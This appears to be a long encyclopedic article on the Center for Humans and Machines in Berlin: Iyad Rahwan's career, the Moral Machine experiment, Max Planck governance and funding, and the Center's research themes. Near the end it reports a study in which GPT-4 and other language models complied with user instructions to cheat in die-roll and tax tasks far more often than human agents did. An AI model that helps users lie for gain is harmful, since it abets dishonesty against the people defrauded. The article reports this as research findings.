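# The Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development: its founding and development

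## How Iyad Rahwan moved from MIT to Berlin and founded the Center

The Center for Humans and Machines (CHM; in German, Forschungsbereich Mensch und Maschine) is a research center in Berlin that studies how intelligent machines behave and how they change human behaviour and society. It is part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which dates from 1963 and studies human development and education. The Institute belongs to the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation that runs more than 80 other institutes. Iyad Rahwan, a Syrian-Australian computer scientist, founded the Center in July 2019 and still heads it. He is a director, which in the Max Planck Society means a senior scientist who leads a research center and helps run an institute.

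Rahwan came to Berlin from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By then he was known well outside computer science, mainly for an online experiment in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in a fatal accident. He had also just led a group of scientists that proposed studying AI systems much as biologists study animals.

### Career before Berlin

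Rahwan comes from Aleppo. He studied informatics at UAE University in Abu Dhabi and then information technology at Swinburne University and the University of Melbourne, where he completed his doctorate in 2005, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *New Director*, the announcement of his appointment. He taught informatics at the British University in Dubai, first as lecturer and then as senior lecturer. In 2010 he became an associate professor at the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology in Abu Dhabi. (His staff page, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan*, lists an assistant professorship at Masdar before that one.)

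Rahwan already had a tie to MIT through Masdar, which MIT had helped to set up. Much of his work in those years was on how to get large numbers of strangers to act together quickly. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Iyad Rahwan* page, in 2012 he led the winning team in the Tag Challenge, a US State Department contest to find people in distant cities within 12 hours. The team had only photographs of the people and recruited searchers through social media.

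Rahwan joined the Media Lab in 2015 as an associate professor of media arts and sciences and started a group there called Scalable Cooperation. An early version of the MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation* page lists two aims for the group: to understand how technology is reshaping human cooperation, and to design new ways of extending cooperation to very large numbers of people. Self-driving cars fitted the first aim. In 2016 Rahwan, the psychologist Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. This is a familiar cooperation problem, since everyone prefers that other people buy the self-sacrificing car.

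### The Moral Machine experiment

In June 2016 the group opened the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. The car can stay on course or swerve, but someone dies either way, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Its first author, Edmond Awad, was a postdoctoral researcher in Rahwan's group.

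The researchers needed such numbers because a dozen preferences, such as saving many lives rather than few or the young rather than the old, combine into millions of possible accidents. An ordinary survey can measure such preferences individually, but its sample is too small to cover the combinations. So the site presented its dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the software drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities. Those twelve included two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. In all twelve, the software also randomly varied whether both groups were pedestrians or one was inside the car, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would survive if the car stayed on course.

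The team separated these influences with conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the weight of each feature from choices between bundles of features. For each feature, they took the probability that users spared characters who had it, subtracted the probability for characters with the opposite feature, and averaged over all combinations of the other features. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young, meaning that users spared the young in roughly three choices in four. Users also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives.

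Among the nearly half a million users who filled in a survey about themselves, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion had little effect on their choices, while country had a larger one. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, for example) and a Southern one (Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Users from countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and users from more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

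The finding about age conflicted with the advice of a German ethics commission, which had proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars should never distinguish between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think regulators had to follow public opinion on this point, but they warned that a strong backlash would follow when a car sacrificed a child.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the data. Visitors chose to take part, so a country's sample might differ considerably from its population, and the scenarios assumed that a car knows for certain who is in the road and who will die. In their defence, they pointed out that the national differences were consistent with older maps of world cultures. This is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, but much weaker evidence for how strongly any one country's population holds a preference.

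A more basic problem is that the website made users pick a victim, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some people that option. They asked 2,352 Americans and Britons about one feature at a time. About half could choose between only two answers, and their results closely matched those of the Moral Machine. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When asked about gender, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray also argued that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but it would not follow that anybody wants racist cars on the road.

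Rahwan and his co-authors replied in the same issue of Nature. They first objected that the survey's first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and the elderly indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although a clear majority still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. The reply also included unpublished data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after a session, one for each of the nine preferences, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider, the settings for age still clearly favoured the young, but the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint.

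The two sides are closer than their exchange might suggest. On gender, fitness and status, equal treatment is the most common answer by either method once people can give it, so the critics were right about those. The two sides still disagree about age. About 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted equal treatment of children and the elderly. The slider data do not settle the disagreement, because each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices, not at the midpoint, and this probably pulled answers towards the estimate.

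### "Machine behaviour"

While the Moral Machine measured what people think of machines, Rahwan's other well-known work from this period is about the machines themselves. He recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that in October 2017 he and Manuel Cebrian, a Media Lab colleague, were sitting in Harvard Yard, looking for a way to describe their kind of research. He thought of his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, and wondered why Couzin was not studying online bots and why only computer scientists studied algorithms.

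In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) turned this into a proposal for a new field. The article has 23 authors, including economists, biologists, anthropologists and researchers at Microsoft, Facebook and Google. They begin with the many decisions that algorithms already influence, such as which news people see, who gets a loan and who gets parole. They argue that the code often isn't enough to work out what such a system will do, because its behaviour also depends on the data that trained it and on the people and other programs it interacts with after release. Companies also keep much of the code secret, so outsiders can observe only the inputs and outputs.

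The remaining option is to observe how the systems behave, but the paper argues that researchers lack some of the training this requires. Most people who study AI systems also build them, and they check performance against a benchmark. Few of them have learned to run behavioural experiments or draw causal conclusions from observation. Behavioural scientists have learned this, but they can seldom judge the engineering. Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine a hypothetical example of what a benchmark can miss. Self-driving cars prevent 90% of fatal accidents, but among the deaths that remain, one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians. The cars would pass their tests, and only someone comparing behaviour across manufacturers would notice the difference.

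For a framework the authors went to Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of what an animal does answers four questions, and Rahwan and colleagues carry all four over to machines:

- Mechanism: what triggers the behaviour when it occurs? Early trading programs followed simple rules that set off a purchase or a sale.
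- Development: how did this particular machine acquire the behaviour? A trading program that learns from its own results can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from the market's responses.
- Function: what does the behaviour achieve that makes it persist and spread? Firms copy profitable trading strategies, either because developers change employers or because rivals work out what a program is doing.
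- Evolution: what history lies behind it? Early decisions about the design of microprocessors still influence how computers work.

The answers complement one another. A bird sings as it does both because it learned the song and because its ancestors evolved to learn songs. "Machine behaviour" argued that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. It also described limits to the comparison with animals. An animal inherits its traits once, from two parents, whereas software has a designer with a purpose, and a change to one car can reach millions of others through an update.

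Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that the group had labelled a field more than invented one, and that a name backed by eminent co-authors would help people take the work seriously. He also brought up an objection from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who thinks that describing machines as agents takes responsibility away from the people behind them. He answered that biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without crediting them with free will. This answer defends the word "behaviour" but does less to address Bryson's worry about responsibility, because a company could still blame its algorithm however carefully scientists define their terms.

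### The appointment

Rahwan's move took more than a year from first announcement to completion, though short biographies tend to give it a single date. The press service idw published the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement, *New Director*, on 16 April 2019. The manuscript of "Machine behaviour", which Rahwan and colleagues published on 24 April, already lists the Center as one of his affiliations, after two at MIT. The Center started in July 2019, and he moved into his Berlin office that summer. He remained an associate professor at MIT until June 2020.

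For about a year Rahwan held both posts, and his reply to Bigman and Gray, from March 2020, lists both addresses. This overlap matters when judging the Center by its publications, because *Humans and Machines*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's own account of 2019 to 2023, includes research that members of the Center did while they were still at MIT, as well as work from the transition. The Moral Machine experiment and "Machine behaviour" date from the Media Lab years. The Center inherited their ideas and some of the people. The MIT Media Lab now describes the Scalable Cooperation group as no longer active.

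Ulman Lindenberger, the psychologist who was then the Institute's managing director, explained the appointment in terms of the Institute's traditional subject. "Digitization poses new developmental tasks for the individual as well as society," he said, and Rahwan's research would help to show how people could master them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development set the new Center four questions:

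- How do individuals and whole societies deal with algorithms that take part in social life?
- How can a community shape the interplay of humans and machines according to its own values?
- How can artificial intelligence and machine learning benefit the individual and society?
- What form should education and work take when institutions become virtual?

The last of these is closest to the Institute's existing work. The Institute chose Rahwan, a computer scientist who had spent years publishing with psychologists and economists. A psychologist with an interest in technology could have taken on most of the list and would have been a more obvious choice for an institute of human development. Rahwan said in the announcement that his questions needed a dialogue between computing and the social and behavioural sciences.

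He did not say there why he was leaving MIT, and the conversation Quanta Magazine published in August 2019 does not mention his reasons either. He gave them later, in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The challenges posed by the information revolution are no longer just computer science problems* (2023). He said the Max Planck Society trusts its researchers and gives them a scientific freedom "that probably does not exist elsewhere", which lets them work on big questions over the long term. He also liked living in Berlin, a cosmopolitan, multilingual city. He was speaking to his own employer and with hindsight, which is reason for some caution about the praise, though he also said German science could use more support from private donors. His best-known work at MIT had relied on a grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, an outside body.

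## How the Max Planck Society houses, funds and assesses the Center

The Center and the Institute are parts of the Max Planck Society, a registered association under private law, and neither is a separate legal entity. Taxpayers provide most of the Society's money, but it is not a state body. Under the *Statutes of the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), institutes generally have no legal capacity. Their heads can handle everyday business in the Society's name but cannot take out a loan or go to court for it.

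An institute consists of departments, which this one calls research centers. Their directors form a board, and one of them serves as managing director, as Lindenberger did in 2019. Ralph Hertwig, who studies how people make decisions, held the post in July 2023, when he signed the editorial of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Spotlight 2023* (2023). Lindenberger held it again by October 2026, according to the institute's *Session Program* (2026). These dates do not show whether Rahwan served a term in between.

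The Society could have founded a new institute for Rahwan's subject, but that requires a two-thirds majority in its Senate, the highest decision-making body, and usually a large investment. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development already had a library, laboratories and an administration. In March 2023 the Society bought the building next door, which adds 3,600 square metres. The Institute plans to go from 11 laboratories to 17 by the early 2030s and to keep them open to every center and group, according to its *Spotlight 2026* (2026). Much of the new equipment, including two brain scanners, is for neuroscience, but a planned extension of the virtual-reality laboratory is closer to the Center's interests.

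### How the Society appoints a director

A brochure from the year of Rahwan's appointment, the Max Planck Society's *Evaluation* (2019), describes the usual procedure:

1. Four years before a director retires, the Society asks the institute what the department should study next and, where appropriate, whom it would suggest as a successor.
2. A committee of Max Planck scientists and outside experts examines the proposed subject, its long-term prospects and the possible candidates.
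3. Once there is a candidate, up to 15 other internationally known scientists give written opinions.
4. If the committee and the referees leave no doubt, the senior scientists of the relevant section of the Society discuss the proposal. The Society has three sections, one of them for the human sciences.
5. After a positive recommendation, the president negotiates with the candidate. The Senate considers the appointment twice, and then the president makes it.

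German universities usually rank several candidates for a professorship, but the Society keeps no such list. If a candidate fails to convince, the search starts again. The directors of the receiving institute can suggest names, but they do not sit on the committee, and the statutes bar them from voting on the section's recommendation. Lindenberger explained Rahwan's appointment to the public, but under these rules people elsewhere in the Society made the decision.

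The procedure follows from the Harnack principle, named after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the Society's predecessor. The Society builds its institutes around individual researchers, and it takes up a subject only if it can recruit one of the world's leading scientists in that field. Once appointed, directors choose what to research, in what order and by what methods. Rahwan was therefore free to move away from the four questions that the Institute announced for the Center in 2019.

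He also hires the Center's staff and decides how to spend its budget. In return, the heads of institutes report to the president every year and let the Society's auditors examine their accounts. They also need approval from the Executive Committee, which manages the Society, before accepting outside money, unless the committee has given a general authorisation.

Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), a directorship normally lasts seven years, and the Executive Committee renews it for another seven unless there is reason for a closer review. In that case, five scientists from other institutes investigate and make a recommendation. A director who loses the post can appeal to the Senate, and still stays on as a scientist with the resources for independent research. Rahwan started in July 2019, so a standard first term would have ended in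 mid-2026. He still heads the Center, which suggests that the Society renewed his directorship.

A university laboratory that depends on grants works under much tighter limits. The professor may have a permanent job, but the staff depend on the next successful application, and each grant pays for a project that applicants had to describe in advance. The Institute also has grant-funded groups. Douglas Garrett, for example, led a junior research group there under the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether Programme, which funds such groups for six years, until the funding ended in 2022. The group then continued as part of Lindenberger's center, but the chart of June 2026 no longer lists it.

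A director does not need a funding committee's approval to start a project that may take years or fail. The Society's evaluation rules explicitly allow for this risk. The drawback is that so much depends on one person's judgment, which is why the Society puts such effort into the appointment.

### Core funding and outside money

The federal government and the states each pay half of the Max Planck Society's core funding. The core funding came to €2,187.9 million in 2025, according to the Society's accounts. It had grown by about 3% each year, from €2,006.7 million in 2022 to €2,064.9 million in 2023 and €2,127.1 million in 2024.

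The governments agreed on this rate for 2021 to 2030 in the Pact for Research and Innovation, in which they promised Germany's large research organisations regular increases. The pact makes planning easier but does not protect the funding from inflation. German consumer prices rose by almost 6% in 2023, about twice as fast as the Society's core funding.

The Max Planck Society's *Annual Financial Statements* for 2024 show €310.3 million in outside funding for particular projects, about one-seventh the amount of the Society's core funding.

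By its own figures, the Institute spent about €8 million in third-party funding from January 2020 to March 2023 and about €10.77 million from January 2023 to March 2026. Average annual spending rose by about a third, from roughly €2.5 million to €3.3 million. The number of projects stayed at around 50 a year, so the average project must have become more expensive. Part of the increase may be a recovery from the pandemic, which stopped much of the Institute's data collection in the first period.

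These figures cover the whole Institute, and the statistics in its two magazines include no budget for the Center. The Institute's *Third-Party Funding* lists 27 outside-funded projects, including 11 at Hertwig's center and one at Rahwan's. In that one project, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency is funding from 2024 to 2028, Hiromu Yakura and his partners study how AI changes behaviour and social norms, and how those changes affect later AI models. The list may be incomplete, since the Institute counts 50 projects a year, but the large difference between the two centers suggests that Rahwan's relies mainly on core funding.

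Max Planck money paid for the Center's study of face-blurring, for example. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction partners*, Nils Köbis, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people treat others worse when a filter blurs the others' appearance. Participants consistently behaved more selfishly towards blurred people than towards people whose appearance was unaltered. The study also drew on another center at the Institute, Hertwig's, to which Lorenz-Spreen belonged.

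French and other outside funds supported a much larger survey. For *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Mengchen Dong, Jane Conway and colleagues (2024) questioned 10,000 people, 500 in each country. Participants rated how much they feared AI doing the work of doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. They also judged which psychological traits each job requires and how far AI could have them. People were more afraid where they thought AI fell short of a job's requirements, and this gap helped predict how fears differed between countries.

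Jean-François Bonnefon, Rahwan's long-standing collaborator in Toulouse, co-wrote the survey, which probably explains the French money. Funding that comes through a co-author need not appear in the Institute's accounts, so they may understate how much outside money supports the Center's research.

### What happens to a center when its director leaves

The Institute's 2023 organisation chart shows four research centers: Hertwig's Center for Adaptive Rationality, Lindenberger's Center for Lifespan Psychology, Rahwan's Center for Humans and Machines, and the Center for the History of Emotions under the historian Ute Frevert. By June 2026 the chart no longer included Frevert's center but had two new ones, both in neuroscience.

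Simone Kühn heads the Center for Environmental Neuroscience, which studies how physical surroundings affect the brain. In 2023 she already led a smaller research group at the Institute. Mara Mather's Center for Affective and Autonomic Neuroscience was due to start in autumn 2026 and to study ageing, emotions and the links between body and brain. The Institute announced her appointment on 1 September.

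The history center probably closed because Frevert retired, though the charts do not give a reason. Frevert turned 70 in 2024, and directors become emeriti when they reach retirement age, according to the Max Planck Society's *Scientific Members and Emeriti*. Under the Harnack principle, the Society may then drop the subject, so the closure does not imply that it thought the research was poor. Some work continued for a while, since two outside-funded projects under the history center's name were due to run until 2025.

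The same could happen to the Center for Humans and Machines. The Institute has a department for this subject because Rahwan is there, and when he retires the Society will decide afresh what the department should study. The Society also closes departments whose field has become well established at universities, so if machine behaviour became an ordinary university subject, the Society might spend the money on something newer. Because directors are free to choose their subject, a successor need not continue it, whereas a university department with a fixed subject would normally look for another professor in the same field.

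### The Scientific Advisory Board

The Scientific Advisory Board is the main check on a director between appointment and retirement. Each institute has one, normally with five to fifteen members, nearly all from outside the Society. The president appoints members for six years, extendable to nine. The Institute proposes at least twice as many names as there are places, but the president can choose others.

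The board usually meets every three years. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023), the Institute first prepares a status report with up to ten pages on each department, covering its research, staff, funding and plans. The members then visit for several days, hear presentations from the directors about their work, and talk separately with doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. They assess the quality and originality of the research, the use of money and the treatment of junior scientists. They give no grades, and under the rules they should rely mainly on qualitative judgment and use numerical indicators with care.

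Within two months of the visit, the chair sends a written report to the Society's president, who asks the Institute for a detailed response. Every six years the board carries out an extended evaluation, in which at least two further experts compare institutes in related fields. If the verdict on a department is clearly negative, the Executive Committee can then cut its planned budget, normally by no more than 25%.

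The board's assessments are confidential, but the Institute's research reports, which are its own account of its work, are public. The status report must also include funding figures for each department, so the board probably sees a budget for the Center that outsiders do not. The board last met from 7 to 9 October 2026, so its report is due in early December.

Two members of recent boards, Nicholas Christakis of Yale University (2023 and 2026) and David Parkes of Harvard University (2023), had co-written "Machine behaviour" with Rahwan. The Max Planck Society acknowledges that specialised fields have few leading experts, and that connections between these experts can be closer than an objective evaluation would ideally allow.

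Under the March 2023 rules, current or planned close cooperation generally excludes a member from the board or from assessing the department concerned. If there was a joint publication in the six years before a meeting, the president decides case by case, in consultation with the vice president responsible. "Machine behaviour" came out in April 2019, so it fell within that period for the 2023 board but not for the October 2026 meeting. The board must disclose potential conflicts, and any measures it took, in its confidential report to the president.

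## What the Center set out to study, and how its programme has changed

Max Planck directors choose what to research, so Rahwan could change the Center's programme whenever AI changed. Its stated aims have changed little since 2023, but its projects have moved towards language models and, increasingly, towards training them.

### From digitisation to AI

In April 2019 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development presented the Center as a response to digitisation. The announcement described algorithms that determine who gets a job or a visa, or goes to jail, as "powerful societal institutions". Rahwan wanted to know how machines "can work for us without manipulating or harming us". He said society was drawing up "a new social contract" for the digital age and should negotiate the rules for using algorithms.

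In its research report for 2023, the Institute wrote that the Center's mission was to "understand, anticipate, and shape major disruptions" from digital media and AI to how people "think, learn, work, play, cooperate, and govern". The aim to anticipate disruptions was new. The Center's questions in 2019 were mostly about algorithms already in use, but by 2023 it also wanted to study technologies that did not exist yet.

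The sentence was still on the Center's home page in May and late November 2026. A job advertisement from August, the Institute's *Postdoctoral Fellow* (2026), drops "digital media" and mentions only AI. Since the home page kept the older wording, the omission probably reflects a change in emphasis rather than a new mission.

The work itself has changed more. In 2023 the Center employed computer scientists mainly to build and measure the systems it wanted to study. Developing new computational tools was not its main aim, and it published mostly outside computer science. The position advertised in August 2026 required a doctorate in a computational field, while experience with human participants was only "a strong plus". The new researcher might fine-tune language models (train them further) using rewards from social interactions. One advertisement is weak evidence of a trend, but three of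 the six projects in the Institute's *Summer Internships 2026 (voluntary)* (2026) also involve training language models.

### Three guiding concepts

The 2023 report names three concepts that help the Center choose its research questions: machine behaviour, science fiction science and superminds.

Rahwan and his co-authors proposed the machine behaviour approach in 2019. At the Center, it includes how people perceive machines and change their own behaviour in response, so a study of machine behaviour can be done with human subjects alone. The Institute's web page on this approach, *Concept 1*, had hardly changed by April 2026.

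Science fiction science means experiments that simulate a future technology and measure how people act and judge under it.

"Superminds" is Thomas Malone's term for groups of people combined with institutions, communication technology and AI. The Center's argument for studying them starts from the theory that people came to dominate the Earth less through individual intelligence than through culture, the knowledge and norms they learn from one another. Smartphones and social media now let far larger groups coordinate, and software is changing how people create and share culture. Rahwan's group therefore expected competition between superminds, more than between individuals or purely human groups, to shape future progress. The forecast is very broad and more useful as a source of questions than as a directly testable hypothesis.

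The Center has since revised its programme. The current web version of the Institute's *Guiding Concepts* replaces competition among superminds with "evolutionary dynamics". In 2023 a supermind was defined as a group of humans with AI among its aids. The definition now includes AI systems as members of the group, building culture and institutions together with humans.

### Five themes, and what "safety" means

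The Center sorted its projects into five themes, and the Institute's *Current Research Themes* gives each a question:

- Behavioural AI safety and ethics: what risks arise when humans and intelligent machines interact, and how can people reduce them?
- Cooperative AI: what helps humans cooperate with machines, or with each other through machines?
- AI-mediated communication: how will AI alter the way humans interact?
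- AI, work and governance: how should people govern AI, and how will AI govern them?
- AI-driven cultural evolution: how will AI speed up the evolution of culture and innovation?

Education was one of the Center's founding questions in 2019 but has no theme of its own. One of the 2026 internships returns to it with a project on language models as teachers. A model trained to be helpful tends to give students the answer, which does little to help them learn. The project instead rewards a "teacher" model when a weaker "student" model can solve new, related problems.

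"Safety" in the first theme differs from what the word usually means at an AI company. The Center studies the person and the machine together, whereas technical alignment researchers mostly study the model and try to make it do what its developers or users intend. This difference matters because a model can follow its user's wishes perfectly and still do harm if the user wants to cheat. Köbis and Rahwan (2021), in *The science of machine behaviour*, had already reviewed the evidence that machines can corrupt human morals and considered the risk that AI agents could be bad role models.

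An experiment described in the Institute's *Behavioral AI Safety & Ethics* shows the approach. Participants who could earn more money by lying first read advice written by either a person or an algorithm. Advice to be honest had little effect, but advice to lie made people lie more, and the algorithm's advice did so as much as the person's. Telling participants that an algorithm had written the advice did not reduce its effect, which weakens the case for policies that rely on labelling AI output.

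Some of the Center's newer work is much closer to technical alignment. In another project from the internship list, communities write a "constitution" for a language model, and researchers train the model on it and the communities' feedback, then test whether the model credibly represents the group. The project uses ordinary alignment techniques, but it is also about whose values a model should have, a question already present in the 2019 announcement.

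### The science fiction science method

Rahwan's interview in the Institute's 2026 magazine was headlined "We need to anticipate the traffic jams of AI before they happen". He borrowed the image from a remark, passed on by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car.

Society can still steer a technology early on, but knows little then about what it will do. By the time anyone can measure its effects, habits and laws have formed around it and are hard to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), published in Nature, proposes experiments as a partial way out of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma.

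The researchers choose a technology that does not exist yet but probably will, and simulate it. They randomly assign participants to different versions of that future and measure what the participants do and think. In the researchers' early studies of self-driving cars, for example, the versions were hypothetical regulations. Participants said whether they would support a government that introduced the regulation and whether they would buy a car that followed it. Futures studies, an older field, also explores what technology might bring, but it mostly collects expert opinion and rarely uses control groups.

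Rahwan and his co-authors concede that these experiments cannot be valid in the usual sense, because the world the results should apply to does not exist and may never do so. Participants may imagine their future selves poorly, since people often mispredict their feelings even in familiar situations. Researchers may also simulate the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about enhancing their minds with nanotechnology, which then developed in other directions. Society may also change, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

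More realistic simulations can help with the first of these problems. Participants who are given only a written description fill the gaps themselves, sometimes from science fiction. Research on self-driving cars therefore moved from text and still pictures to the interactive graphics of the Moral Machine, and later to virtual reality. Other researchers use a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person plays the machine. In one experiment, participants worked for a robot boss. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watching through cameras made its decisions. Nobody yet knows how well these methods work, and a vivid simulation might even push participants towards the experimenters' own idea of the future.

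Realism doesn't help if the technology or the society turns out differently than expected, so the authors also advise researchers to choose modest topics. The technology should have reached at least level 4 on NASA's nine-level readiness scale, which means a small prototype. Its effects should be moderate and appear within the time an experiment takes. For example, researchers could test how acceptable people find it for parents to select embryos for certain traits, but they could hardly test how the stigma attached to the rejected traits would develop over the years. The authors expect AI as a whole to be too disruptive for such experiments and suggest studying narrower applications, such as autonomous medical triage.

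This is sensible advice, but the method works best on moderate changes, and the Center's mission is to anticipate "major disruptions". The Center therefore needs other methods for the largest changes. The paper mentions computer simulations of whole populations as a supplement, though these depend on assumptions about how people behave.

There is also little evidence so far that the method predicts well. In the article's two case studies, on self-driving cars and on cooperation with autonomous agents, researchers asked questions that later became practical. The work on cars also informed policy recommendations. But neither case study includes a comparison of participants' answers with what people did once the technology arrived. In earlier experiments, researchers found that people cooperate less with a benevolent machine than with a person because they consider it acceptable to exploit machines.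 Researchers could now check whether people treat AI customer-service agents that way.

### Delegation to AI, from project to publication

The Center's researchers began studying dishonest delegation in 2022. The 2023 report listed the study as ongoing, and Nature published it in September 2025. The researchers used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll, report the number, and receive that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a six earns 60.

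Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. There were three ways to instruct the machine:

- Rules: participants stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Training data: they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six.
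- A goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The table shows the share of participants who cheated at least partly. The 2025 figures are the remainder after subtracting the honest participants.

| How participants reported | 2023 report | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | about 5% | about 5% |
| Through rules | about a quarter | about 25% |
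| Through training data | almost half | about 50% |
| Through a goal | 87.6% | about 85% |

Both accounts probably describe the same experiments, so their close match is not independent confirmation. However, a second study repeated the conditions with 801 people, except that those offered a machine could choose to report for themselves instead. The results were very similar among those who delegated.

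Köbis and colleagues propose moral cost as the explanation. Most people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without spelling it out. Two results fit this explanation less well. People who wrote rules had to spell out any lie, yet writing rules still reduced honesty from 95% to about 75%, which the researchers had not expected. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered.

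The comparison between methods also has a weakness. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as a cheat 86% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate of 85%. Participants were clearly not choosing at random, because between a third and a half of the cheats chose maximum profit, when chance would give one in six. The main results also held when the team relabelled the dial and when it analysed the reported rolls on a continuous scale. Even so, turning a dial by one notch is a milder act than reporting a false number, and the 85% probably overstates how many people set out to lie.

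The published paper goes well beyond the 2023 plan by including language models. In its third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, and 975 others played the human agents. The writers classified only about a quarter of their free-text instructions as dishonest, roughly the same as the rate of dishonesty with explicit rules. The most alarming figure, which came from the dial, therefore does not apply to someone typing a request to a chatbot.

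The earlier report stated that people lower their moral standards more when they delegate to algorithms than to humans. The paper is more cautious on this point. In the die-roll task with written instructions, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. The Institute's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, mentions "some evidence" of a difference across this task and a second one about tax.

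The agents differed much more clearly. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and humans in 42%, although the humans could earn a bonus for following the instructions. In the tax task, where participants could under-report their income, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more than people did. The most effective warning the researchers tried on the models was a message in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in that task, but this is hard to apply widely and depends on the cooperation of the user who wants to cheat.

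These compliance rates may not hold for current systems, since all four models date from 2023 or 2024. The stakes were also tiny, and the main samples came from the United States. The finding about people will probably hold longer than the one about models, because it depends on how an interface lets users express a request rather than on how a particular model responds.

Other researchers have begun to build on this work. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) discusses the delegation results but models a different process. It assumes that people's moral preferences stay fixed during an interaction, while an AI system changes which actions are possible and therefore which kinds of people do well. A population's morals can then shift over time without any individual becoming less honest.

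### Machine culture

"Machine culture" has been a theme at the Center from the start, but its meaning has changed. In October 2019, Rahwan sought a postdoctoral researcher to study how public discussion of AI spreads through news and social media, with machines as the topic but not as participants (*Postdoctoral Research Position on Machine Culture, Center for Humans and Machines, Berlin/Germany*).

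*Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines machine culture as culture that machines transmit or generate. The paper starts from the idea that culture evolves somewhat as species do, through variation, transmission and selection, and argues that AI now affects all three. Image generators add variation by combining familiar ideas, as in a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado. Chatbots transmit knowledge, and recommender systems influence which songs, products and people find an audience.

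The best evidence in the paper comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would choose in that position only once in 10,000 times. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began to invent others that neither humans nor AlphaGo had played before.

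Go shows that people can learn from a machine's discovery, but it doesn't show what makes such a discovery last. *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution?* (Max Planck Neuroscience, August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 participants in which the Center tested this. Participants played a game for points in which the best strategy was to accept small losses early for much larger gains later. Each successive generation of players could observe successful solutions from the one before. Some groups were entirely human, while others began with AI agents that had already learned the best strategy.

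In the human groups, only one of 600 participants discovered that strategy. In most of the groups that began with AI, people adopted it and passed it on over several generations. The researchers argue that a machine's discovery can last if humans would struggle to find it alone, can learn it, and can easily see its advantage. They built the task to meet these conditions, so the experiment shows that machine discoveries can enter human culture but not how often real ones will. A scientific result that few people can follow, for example, might fail the second condition.

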